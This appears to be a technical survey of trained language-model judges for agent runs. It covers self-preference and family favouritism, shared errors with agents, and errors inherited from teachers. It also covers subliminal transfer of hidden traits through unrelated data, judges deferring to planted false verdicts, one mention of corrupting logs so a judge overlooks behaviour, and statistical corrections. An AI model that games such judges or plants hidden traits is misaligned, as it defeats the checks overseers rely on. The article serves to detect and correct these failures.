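*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger control. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who had written them. For each answer, the researchers took the average rank given by the other seven models and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. A positive result means that the model placed its own answer closer to first than the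 others did on average.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 positions out of a possible seven. GPT-5.6 Sol did so the most. The published figures imply that the outside judges ranked its answers about 4.7th on average, while Sol ranked them about 1.7th.

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers 0.97 positions higher than the outside judges did, which Ansari and colleagues describe as a smaller effect. But the outside judges already gave those answers an average rank of about 2.0, so 0.97 is close to the maximum possible gain of about one position.

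Two other measures from the same study gave quite different pictures.

| Judge | Rank bias (positions) | Score bias (0–5 scale) | Own answer ranked above a competitor's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |

Terra gave its own answers lower marks than the other judges did but ranked them far higher. This can happen if Terra marks all answers strictly, since that doesn't affect the ranking. Qwen's answers usually lost even in Qwen's own ranking, so Qwen would look unbiased by win rate alone. Rank bias is the most useful of these measures for choosing between agents, because it compares how different judges rank the same answer and isn't affected by general strictness.

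Hiding the models' names does little to prevent the bias. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names for 200 of the questions, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 positions. Removing the scoring criteria left the bias about the same. In a second test, where the models acted as doctors in conversations with simulated patients, the bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions.

The study can't yet show whose ranking is right because doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers. Sol's ranking may reflect real strengths that the other models missed. But it seems unlikely that all eight models judged their own answers more accurately than the rest of the panel did.

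### PRIMEAPE's human and control judges

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favoured answers from their own model or family more than both human annotators and control judges did. The annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and chose the better answer or a tie on five criteria.

In nine of the 12 related pairings, the judge favoured the related model by between 5.2 and 11.0 points. The largest effect was GPT-5's preference for answers by an old version of GPT-4. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but disfavoured the old GPT-4's by 7.0, and Llama-3.3-70B disfavoured its own by 3.2. A judge from the same family as an agent is therefore worth testing for favouritism, but we can't infer the result from the relationship alone.

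The average effect was largest for overall quality (5.7 points) and naturalness (5.3) and smallest for safety (1.7). The safety result is weak evidence about favouritism in judging violations, because the annotators called 94.6% of the safety comparisons a tie and the benchmark left out refusals. The human reference is also imperfect, because one annotator labelled each pair and somebody else then reviewed it.

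### Why the figures can't be compared

The figures 23.6%, 0.307, 1.22 and 11.0 measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the judges by bias.

| Study | Reference for the judge's preference | Unit | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The teacher of the competing student | Relative difference in win rate, averaged over two judges | −3.5% to 27.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | Three reference judges | Points of win rate | 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B, 41.7 for the 0.5B version |
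| Yang and colleagues | The judge's own choices between other models' answers | Difference in the share of pairs won in both orders | −0.229 to 0.307 |
| Ansari and colleagues | Seven outside judges | Positions in a ranking of eight | 0.32 to 2.94 |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | Human annotators and control judges | Percentage points | 5.2 to 11.0 in nine of 12 pairings |

A change in rank can be converted to win rate. Moving up one position in a ranking of eight means beating one more of seven competitors, so 1.22 positions equals about 17 points of win rate. That looks larger than anything Mikhailov and colleagues found, but the comparison isn't fair because the models, questions and references are all different, and Mikhailov's judges, unlike Ansari's, could declare a tie.

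Li and colleagues' score also differs in that it combines two judges, which may lean in opposite directions. If each judge favours its own student by 9 points, the score is about 18%, so reading it as one judge's bias would double that bias.

### Evidence from agent runs

Pisupati and colleagues are the only group covered here that tested for favouritism on trajectories. In Counsel, their dataset of human-reviewed flags, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B each judged runs by Qwen3-235B and by GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the GPT-OSS family. The group tested whether each judge flagged a smaller share of steps when the agent came from its own family, and found no significant difference.

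That test could easily miss favouritism, because it doesn't control for the agents' quality. All the judges flagged GPT-OSS-20B more often than Qwen3 on the customer-service tasks, so it was probably the weaker agent. A GPT judge might overlook some of GPT-OSS-20B's mistakes and still flag it more often than Qwen3.

The human reviews allow a better comparison. The table shows the number of flags on the customer-service runs. A flag at the right step counts as correct even if its explanation was poor.

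| Judge | GPT-OSS-20B, correct | GPT-OSS-20B, false | Qwen3, correct | Qwen3, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 195 | 23 | 119 | 38 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 130 | 89 | 115 | 91 |
| Qwen3-235B | 105 | 12 | 77 | 10 |

With high reasoning effort, the GPT judge raised fewer false flags against its relative than against Qwen3, while the Qwen3 judge raised about as many against each. This could be a sign of favouritism, but the GPT judge was not lenient about real errors. It made 1.6 correct flags on its relative for each one on Qwen3, compared with 1.4 for the Qwen3 judge. Both differences are small enough to be chance. The counts don't show consistent favouritism, but they can't rule out a moderate effect because they come from one set of tasks and two model families.

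### When an earlier verdict influences the judge

A judge unrelated to an agent can still pick up another judge's bias towards it. Companies sometimes run a cheap first check and pass its result to a more careful judge. If the first check uses the agent's own model, any bias in its verdict may influence the second judge.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, measured how strongly such a note affects judges that can run code, query databases and inspect files. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B on five sets of agent runs:

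1. The judge assessed each run three times, and the majority verdict counted.
2. The researchers added a note that an expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict.
3. The judge assessed the run three more times.
4. They counted how many of its originally correct verdicts were now wrong.

The false note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied and then failed the run anyway. In between 67% and 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful changes, the judge similarly reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. The Claude judges also changed their verdicts more often on runs they had investigated for longer.

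In a separate test with Sonnet, notes credited to an earlier language-model judge had less influence than those credited to an expert, but still had a substantial effect. A biased first verdict could therefore bias later ones, although Brown and colleagues planted their notes and didn't use verdicts from related models. On four of the five datasets, false notes of failure did more damage than false notes of success, so wrong failing verdicts may spread more easily than wrong passing ones.

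A one-line instruction not to trust earlier reviews cut Sonnet's harmful changes from 18% to 5%. But when Sonnet had been wrong, the instruction also reduced how often a note with the right verdict corrected it, from 30% to 12%. Leaving earlier verdicts out of the judge's input is probably safer for comparing agents, even though the judge then loses those corrections.

Brown and colleagues also found that Sonnet changed its verdict less often than Opus on two datasets whose runs Sonnet had produced. This might be self-preference, but they didn't test that explanation. If Sonnet favoured its own runs, false notes of failure should change its verdict less often and false notes of success more often, so a test would have to measure the two separately.

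### Matched judges

None of these studies compared matched judges trained with and without one agent's logs, which would show whether such training makes a judge favour that agent. Singh and colleagues varied which models' answers their judges learned from, but didn't test for favouritism.

To run the experiment, a developer would train two judges from the same base model on the same tasks, with equal numbers of runs and equal shares of violations. One training set would include runs by agent A, and the other would have runs by agent C instead. Both judges would then assess new runs by A and by an unrelated agent B. People who don't know which agent produced each run would label the new runs.

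If the judge that had seen agent A's runs missed more of A's violations than the other judge did, but no more of agent B's, seeing those runs would have made it lenient towards A. If it caught more of A's violations without raising more false flags, learning from the runs would have made it better at judging A.

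## What does a judge inherit from the models that wrote or labelled its data?

A judge that applies the same standard to every agent can still favour agents that share a mistake it learned from its teacher. Suppose the kettle shop's courier sends a notice whenever it drops off a parcel. The teacher model treats this notice as confirmation that the warehouse has received the item, although the shop's rule doesn't allow that. It therefore labels refunds based on the notice alone as safe, and the judge learns to do the same. If the shop's agent makes the same mistake, the judge passes all of these refunds. The judge still catches another agent that pays the wrong customer, so a comparison of the two unfairly favours the shop's agent.

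There is good evidence that language models share many errors, and some evidence that a model copies some of its teacher's errors. Traits can also pass between models, under some conditions, through data that seem unrelated to those traits, but nobody seems to have tested whether this affects judges.

### Why overlapping errors matter

Suppose the agent breaks a rule in 100 of 1,000 runs, and the judge gives the wrong verdict on 100 of the same 1,000. If the errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of the runs. If they fall on the same runs, both are wrong on 10%. In between, the share depends on the correlation r between the errors:

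P(both wrong) = 0.1 × 0.1 + r × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09r

| Overlap of errors | Violations missed | False flags | Runs flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (r = 0) | 10 | 90 | 180 | 90% |
| Partly shared (r = 0.3) | 37 | 63 | 126 | 90% |
| Identical (r = 1) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 90% |

Accuracy is the same in all three rows, but in the last row the judge's verdicts give the agent a perfect score. Measuring the judge's recall on this agent's runs would expose the problem, but measuring it on other agents' runs might not, because those agents may break the rules in ways that the judge detects.

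### Similar models and higher scores

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) give the most direct evidence that shared errors raise a judge's scores, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They needed a measure of similarity that didn't simply reward accuracy, because two accurate models often agree even if their mistakes have nothing in common. They started from error consistency, an existing measure that applies Cohen's kappa to whether each model is right or wrong. In the middle row of the table, the agent and the judge are both right or both wrong on 87.4% of the runs, compared with the 82% expected from their accuracies alone, so their error consistency is (0.874 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.3.

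Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores how confident the models are. Goel and colleagues' measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), corrects both for multiple-choice questions. It has the same form, (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), but the observed agreement c_obs and the expected agreement c_exp are now

c_obs = average over questions of Σ_o p_1(o) p_2(o)

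c_exp = p̄_1 p̄_2 + (1 − p̄_1)(1 − p̄_2) × average of 1/(n − 1)

where p_1(o) is the probability that model 1 gives to option o, p̄_1 is the average probability it gives to the correct option, and n is the number of options. Take two models that are each fully confident in one answer and right on 60 of 100 ten-option questions. By chance they would agree on 0.36 + 0.16/9 = 37.8% of the questions. If they agree on 60%, CAPA is 0.222 / 0.622, or 0.36.

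Goel and colleagues compared 9 judges with 39 models on 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. The researchers used the first set of answers to measure similarity. The judges then marked the second set as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Llama was the more accurate of the two on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. Some of the correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After controlling for the assessed model's accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.60 and 0.65 for the five judges under 32 billion parameters, and between 0.35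 and 0.45 for the four larger ones.

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after a finding that recruiters prefer candidates who resemble them, but a judge could produce the same result without any preference. Suppose a judge solved each question itself and passed only the answers that matched its own. Each model's score would be its rate of agreement with the judge, so of two equally accurate models, the one that shared more of the judge's mistakes would score higher. This is the same as the courier-notice problem, and hiding the agents' names or styles wouldn't help.

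The effect may be weaker for violations, because the judge can read the rule and the tool calls instead of relying on what it already knows, though it can still misread the rule. The study is also correlational, and its judges were prompted rather than trained.

### How many of the teacher's errors does a student copy?

In another experiment, Goel and colleagues found that a student model doesn't copy all of its teacher's mistakes. They used models with 1 to 3 billion parameters to label the training data for models with 7 to 9 billion, across 15 language tasks. For comparison, they also trained the larger models on correct labels.

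The small teacher got some test cases wrong that the student trained on correct labels got right. The student trained on the teacher's labels got 71.9% of these cases right, so copying the teacher can explain errors on at most the remaining 28% or so.

Students also gained more from teachers whose answers were less like their own before training. Similarity and gain had a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. This is a reason to pick a teacher unlike the judge's base model. But a judge usually learns from a larger teacher, and it may lack the knowledge to avoid copying that teacher's mistakes as well as these students did.

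Choosing a teacher from another company offers limited protection. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Those models date from early 2025 or before, but a later audit also found shared errors among newer models.

### An audit of 18 models

The audit is by Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*. They tested 18 models from six families, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,000 questions in biology and psychology. Their first measure, the behavioural entanglement index (BEI), captures how often two models fail together beyond what the questions' difficulty explains:

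BEI(i, j) = average over questions of (1 − d)^w × (Y_i Y_j − p_i p_j)

Here d is the share of the other models that fail the question, Y_i is 1 if model i fails and 0 if not, and p_i is the probability that model i fails a question of that difficulty. The exponent w determines how much extra weight easy questions get, and the main results use w = 1.

Suppose 10% of the other models fail a question, and models i and j each have a 10% chance of failing it. If both fail, the question adds 0.9 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.89 to the sum. If all three figures were 80%, a joint failure would add only 0.2 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.07, because most models fail that question.

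The second measure, cumulative information gain (CIG), looks at whether two models that both fail also choose the same wrong option:

CIG(i, j) = (1/T) × Σ (−log c)(Z − c)

The sum runs over the questions that both models fail, T is the total number of questions, and Z is 1 if the two models chose the same wrong option and 0 if not. The chance of a coincidental match, c, depends on how often the other models choose each wrong option. A shared wrong answer therefore adds little to the score if many other models also chose it.

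Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B had the highest scores on both measures, as expected of closely related models. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o chose the same wrong options about as consistently as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did, with a CIG of 0.0525 against 0.0523. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 scored 0.0471. A developer who evaluates a Claude agent with a judge trained on GPT outputs therefore can't assume that the judge's errors are independent of the agent's. Kuai and colleagues point out that their measures don't identify the cause, which could be common training data, similar training methods, or one model learning from another's outputs.

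They then checked whether dependence makes a judge too generous. On 1,000 questions in law and business, they measured each judge's precision, the share of answers it judged right that were right. The drop from a judge's overall precision to its precision on one model's answers had a rank correlation of 0.51 with BEI and 0.52 with CIG. When they used the same dependence scores to predict generosity on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.46.

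These correlations are weaker evidence than Goel and colleagues' because they don't control for the assessed model's accuracy. Precision depends on how common right answers are, so a judge that treats every model alike will still be less precise on a weak model's answers. Weak models also fail more often, so their BEI can be higher. Precision and BEI could therefore be correlated without any dependence between the judge and the model.

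The BEI result on MATH-500 also depends on the choice of w. It was significant only with w = 1, and the correlation was 0.03 with w = 0 and 0.28 with w = 2. The sample is also small. The published p-values are consistent with 34 judge-model pairs on the first test and 26 on the second, which is what two judges would produce, although the paper names three.

Kuai and colleagues also used their scores to give dependent judges less weight in a three-judge vote. Accuracy on held-out questions rose from 84.7% with equal weights to 88.2%. But weighting the judges by accuracy alone gave 88.1%, so correcting for dependence added almost nothing.

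### What filtering removes

The usual remedy for inherited errors is to keep only the teacher's verdicts that match the reference labels. This removes every error that can be detected from the labels, and PRDJudge outperformed its teacher after training on data filtered this way. But the filter also removes cases that were hard for the teacher, and the remaining data can be misleading.

Suppose 100 of the shop's training runs contain a courier notice. In 70 of them, the agent paid based on the notice alone, which is a violation. In the other 30, it also checked with the warehouse. The teacher labels all 100 runs as passes.

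| | Runs | Teacher's verdict | Reference label | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid on the notice alone | 70 | safe | violation | 0 |
| Also checked with the warehouse | 30 | safe | safe | 30 |

The judge now trains on 30 runs with a courier notice, all correctly labelled "safe". In none of these runs was the notice insufficient, so the judge can easily learn the teacher's mistake of treating any refund with a notice as safe, even though every verdict in the training set is correct.

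We don't know how often this happens in practice. Fu and colleagues discarded more than half of the teacher's judging runs, some for wrong scores and others for excessive length or invalid tool calls. The long runs probably included many of the difficult checks, but the paper doesn't report which kinds of criteria lost the most examples. PRDJudge's high overall accuracy doesn't rule out the problem, because a judge can be right on 92% of cases and wrong on nearly all cases of one uncommon type.

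The filter also works only if the labels are independent of the teacher. If a panel of models wrote the labels and misread the rule the same way the teacher did, it would label all 70 violations "safe", and the filter would keep all the teacher's errors.

A developer can easily spot the gap by counting how many safe runs and how many violations remain for each rule after filtering. If filtering removes nearly all the violations of one rule, people can write judgments for some of the discarded runs, or the developer can try another teacher on them. The developer can also show the teacher the correct label, as Zheng and colleagues did for StepGuard.

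### GPT-4o as both agent and teacher

CODA's judge is an example of the filter applied to a training set in which several models had more than one role. GPT-4o produced some of the agent runs and, together with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judgments the judge learned from. Other runs came from an earlier Gemini model and from Qwen2.5-VL, the model on which Sun and colleagues built the judge.

When the same model performs a task and judges the run, it can repeat its own errors. If GPT-4o clicks the wrong menu because it misunderstands the task, it may misunderstand the task again when it judges the run, and call it a success. Sun and colleagues kept only judgments that agreed with verified results, so the judge should not have been trained on such a mistake as a correct example, unless the verification relied on a model with the same misunderstanding.

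But the discarded judgments would include those where GPT-4o misjudged its own work, so the judge had fewer examples of such failures to learn from. Sun and colleagues don't report how many judgments they discarded or how accurate the finished judge was on each agent's runs, so the size of this loss is unknown.

Verification can also be wrong. Some of the runs came from WebArena, a web benchmark, and Lù and colleagues found that the programs used to check results on such benchmarks miss many real successes. If the verified results came from those programs, the filter also discarded correct judgments of success.

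### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A wrong verdict is at least visible to anyone who checks the run. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a kind of inheritance that a reader can't see in the data, and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, summarise and repeat the experiment:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
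2. The teacher continues thousands of number sequences, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers fine-tune a student on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activations in one direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes, and that learning to reproduce those numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. The experiments support this account. Removing the direction while the teacher wrote the data eliminated almost all of the effect, and adding the direction to a model without the instruction produced the effect.

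A teacher model can pass on a skill as well as a preference for an animal. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated instructions, and a student trained on those answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters. The training strengthened an ability the student already had in part. The experiment doesn't show whether a judge can inherit a blind spot in the same way.

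The effect appears only under certain conditions:

- **Related models.** It is stronger when the teacher and the student are built on the same model.
- **The model.** Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and others found it in some Qwen and Gemma models. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports very little change in two Llama-3 students.
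- **The training method.** In Nief and colleagues' experiments, it depended on low-rank adaptation and disappeared when they trained all the weights. A preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. A preference for dolphins didn't pass at all.
- **The context.** The student usually has to see the same standing instruction in training and in testing. When Nief and colleagues trained Qwen with its default instruction and tested it with the same one, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. Without the instruction it never exceeded 13.1%.

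How strongly a student model inherits a trait from its teacher also varies by trait. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students of teachers that preferred owls named owls as their favourite 9% of the time, while students of teachers that preferred the colour crimson named crimson 65% of the time.

Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is too fragile to be a stable channel between models. That seems right for any one trait, but data can be contaminated even when the trait fails to transfer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* recovered approximations of the teacher's hidden instruction from data that had hardly changed the student.

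Judges meet some of these conditions. PRDJudge and CODA's judge were both trained with low-rank adaptation, and a judge usually gets the same instructions in training and in use. But many judges learn from a teacher built on a different model, which makes hidden transfer less likely. Masking the input also means the judge isn't trained to generate the agent's text, so agent logs don't offer the same route for hidden transfer as the number sequences did.

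Someone with access to the logs could also corrupt them to make the judge overlook certain behaviour, so a developer should control who can change the training data.

### Can a hidden trait pass through verdicts alone?

The closest experiments study the transfer of a trait in the opposite direction, from a judge to the model it assesses. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary copy of Qwen2.5-7B wrote five number sequences for each prompt. The judge was a second copy instructed to love a particular animal. The researchers scored each sequence by how much more probable it was with the animal instruction than without it, then labelled the highest-scoring sequence for each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected.

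Training the first copy on these pairs with DPO raised its preference for cats by 5.5 points over a control, compared with 6.5 points when a cat-loving model had written the numbers itself. For lions, the corresponding rises were 9.5 and 1.4 points. So a trait can pass to a student through choices alone, even when the student wrote all the texts being compared. The effect was weakest for pandas. The way of choosing was also artificial, and an ordinary judge wouldn't choose like this.

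Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used scores instead of pairs. Small student models wrote invented words or numbers, and a judge with a favourite animal scored each text by how likely the judge itself was to generate it. The students then trained on the scores with GRPO. The animal preference passed to the student in 17 of 48 settings. A typical shift changed the relative probability of two animal names by only about 7%, and in at least four of the 17 settings the student's actual choice of animal hardly changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family. But when judges favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of those tendencies appeared in the students' answers.

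In both studies, the assessed model learns the trait from the judge. There seems to be no published test of a judge trained only on another model's verdicts on agent runs.

If a developer keeps only the verdicts that match the reference labels and trains the judge on those verdicts without explanations, each target is identical to the reference label, whichever teacher supplied it. The teacher can then influence the judge only by affecting which runs pass the filter. In a variant of their experiment, Magistrali and colleagues trained the student only on the sequences the judge had picked, and the student's preference rose by 0.9 points for cats and 2.0 for lions. Selection alone may therefore carry a trait, but weakly, and their student learned to write the selected texts, whereas a judge with masked inputs only reads the selected runs.

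A hidden trait can pass from teacher to judge more easily through explanations than through verdicts, because a filter that checks only verdicts doesn't change the wording of the explanations. The risk should be greatest when the teacher and the judge share a base model, as when a developer uses one copy of a model to write judgments for training another.

To test this, a developer could instruct one copy of a model to be lenient about late deliveries, leave another copy unchanged, and ask both to judge runs that involve no deliveries. The developer would keep only the runs that both copies judged correctly, then train a separate judge on each copy's verdicts and explanations. The two training sets would have the same runs and verdicts and differ only in the wording of the explanations. If the judge trained on the lenient copy's explanations later approved more late deliveries than the other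 judge, the leniency must have come from that wording.

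## How should a trained judge be tested before its scores are used?

A judge's overall accuracy can hide all of these problems, so a developer should measure its errors separately for each agent it will assess. One procedure does this:

1. Record where the training data came from: which model produced each run, which played the customer, and which wrote, labelled and filtered each judgment. Record the judge's base model too. These notes show which agents are related to the judge.
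2. Hold out every run by some of the agents, and test on tasks and dates that the training data doesn't cover. If the judge learned from an agent it will assess, also test it on that agent's later runs.
3. Draw a random sample of runs by every assessed agent, and have people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts or the agents' names.
4. Report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each agent, with the counts behind them.
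5. Correct each agent's violation rate with that agent's own labels.
6. Repeat the comparison with a judge unrelated to any of the agents.

If the judge has an adjustable pass mark, the developer should set it on labelled runs that are not used to test the judge. Arawjo (2026) notes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that evaluation tools rarely separate the data used to tune a judge from the data used to validate it.

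### Blind labels from people

Reviewers who see the judge's verdict tend to agree with it, which makes the judge look more accurate than it is. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) audits recommendations for items missing from a catalogue. Its labelling form showed reviewers the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulled their labels towards the judge.

The sample also has to include runs that the judge passed, because any violations it missed are in those runs. Wan and colleagues had people blindly re-check only the 71 runs on which a Codex judge and a benchmark's checking program disagreed. The reviewers agreed with the judge more often than with the program. This method can find faulty programs with little human review, but it can't measure the judge's sensitivity because it skips runs that both the judge and the program got wrong.

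When violations are rare, small labelling errors can badly distort the test result. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 100 of 1,000 runs and the judge catches 85 of them. If the reviewers find all 100 but also mark 2% of the clean runs as violations, they add 18 false violations, and the judge flags about one of these. Its measured sensitivity drops from 85% to 86/118, or 73%. A second reviewer should read every run that the first labels a violation, which adds about 12% to the work.

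### Correcting the violation rate

The judge flags some clean runs and misses some violations, so the share of runs it flags is usually different from the true violation rate:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges. The correction works only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are right for the agent being tested. In the example below, the kettle shop trained its judge on agent A's logs, and the judge misses more of A's violations than of B's.

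| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 10% | 10% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 65% | 85% |
| Judge's specificity | 95% | 95% |
| Runs flagged | 11% | 13% |
| Rate corrected with B's sensitivity | 7.5% | 10% |
| Rate corrected with the agent's own sensitivity | 10% | 10% |

If the shop measures sensitivity only on B and uses that figure to correct the results for both agents, A wrongly appears a quarter safer than B. The correction widens the gap between them from 2 points to 2.5.

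Judging more runs only makes the shop more confident in the wrong answer. With 10,000 judged runs per agent, the two-point gap in flags is more than four standard errors wide, so it would be significant on an ordinary test. Arawjo warns against running such tests on raw judge scores, even when the judge agrees well with people. In his simulations with numeric scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect" by several common measures. This is probably because a very consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias looks significant.

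*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case much worse than the kettle shop's. Two judges marked the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind.

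The correction went so wrong because it divides the gap by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are uninformative. In Fiedler's study, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, and the shared correction magnified the false gap about 2.6 times. The other judge was a Gemma model and also rated Gemma 3 too low, so bias towards models from the same family can't explain the error.

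Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between them. A large difference rules out a shared correction, but a small difference doesn't make a shared correction safe. On maths questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind a practically equal model.

Even with separate figures for each agent, a small error in estimated specificity can distort the corrected rate when violations are rare, because the error affects every clean run and most runs are clean. If the shop estimated B's specificity at 93% when it was really 95%, B's corrected rate would be 7.7% instead of 10%. The corrected rate can even be negative. In the catalogue audit, one dataset had only three labelled examples for estimating specificity, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero.

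### How many labels does this take?

The shop could test whether the judge's sensitivity really differs between A and B. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 20 points and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of labelled violations it needs per agent is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.65)² ≈ 70

Since only one run in ten contains a violation, the shop has to label about 700 random runs per agent to find 70 violations. At ten minutes a run, labeling the 1,400 runs for both agents takes about 230 hours. Detecting a 10-point gap, between 75% and 85%, requires about 250 violations per agent, which means labeling about 2,500 runs for each.

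Finding the violations with another judge or injecting them would take less work, but neither method gives a fair sample of the violations that A and B commit on their own.

The shop can use each agent's own labels without first proving that the gap exists. It then has to decide how precise the corrected rate needs to be. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels, half from each class, are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. That may be precise enough to show that an agent breaks rules often, but not to tell two good agents apart. The interval should also allow for runs that resemble one another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrected GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers were similar, and calculated the intervals by resampling whole papers instead of single pairs. A developer with several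 runs per task should likewise resample whole tasks.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a few human labels with many judge verdicts without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Say the shop labels 200 random runs by each agent and has the judge assess another 10,000. People find 20 violations in each labelled sample, and the judge flags 22 of A's labelled runs and 26 of B's. It therefore flags 1 point too many for A and 3 too many for B. Subtracting these errors from the flag rates on the large sets, 11% and 13%, gives 10% for both agents. In general,

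estimated rate = judge's rate on the large set − average of (judge's verdict − human label) on the labelled set

where a violation counts as 1 and a clean run as 0. The estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, as long as the labelled runs are a random sample of the same agent's runs.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative:

estimated rate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the labelled set)

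Setting λ = 0 ignores the judge, and λ = 1 gives the original method. The best value here is about 0.54 for A and 0.62 for B. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the precision of each method. With the shop's numbers, its formulas give the following 95% margins of error, in percentage points.

| Method | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
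| Human labels alone | ±4.2 | ±4.2 |
| Correction with the agent's own sensitivity and specificity | ±6.0 | ±4.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.0 | ±3.4 |
| PPI++ | ±3.4 | ±2.9 |

For agent A, the corrected estimate is less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven real judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers, and found that none would give a corrected estimate more precise than one from the human labels alone.

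With PPI++, the judge's verdicts are worth about 200 extra human labels for agent B, but only about 100 for agent A, whose logs trained the judge. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and the human scores is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. In this example, the squared correlation is 0.51 for B and 0.33 for A. Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the judge is no more capable than the model it assesses, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

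The older correction is still useful when the violation rate changes after the shop collects its labels. Suppose B's rate rises from 10% to 20% in June and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge now flags 21% of B's runs. Prediction-powered inference with the May labels subtracts 3 points and gives 18%, whereas the correction gives (0.21 − 0.05) / 0.80 = 20%. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction for this reason. But a new version of the agent can also change the judge's sensitivity, and then both methods need new labels.

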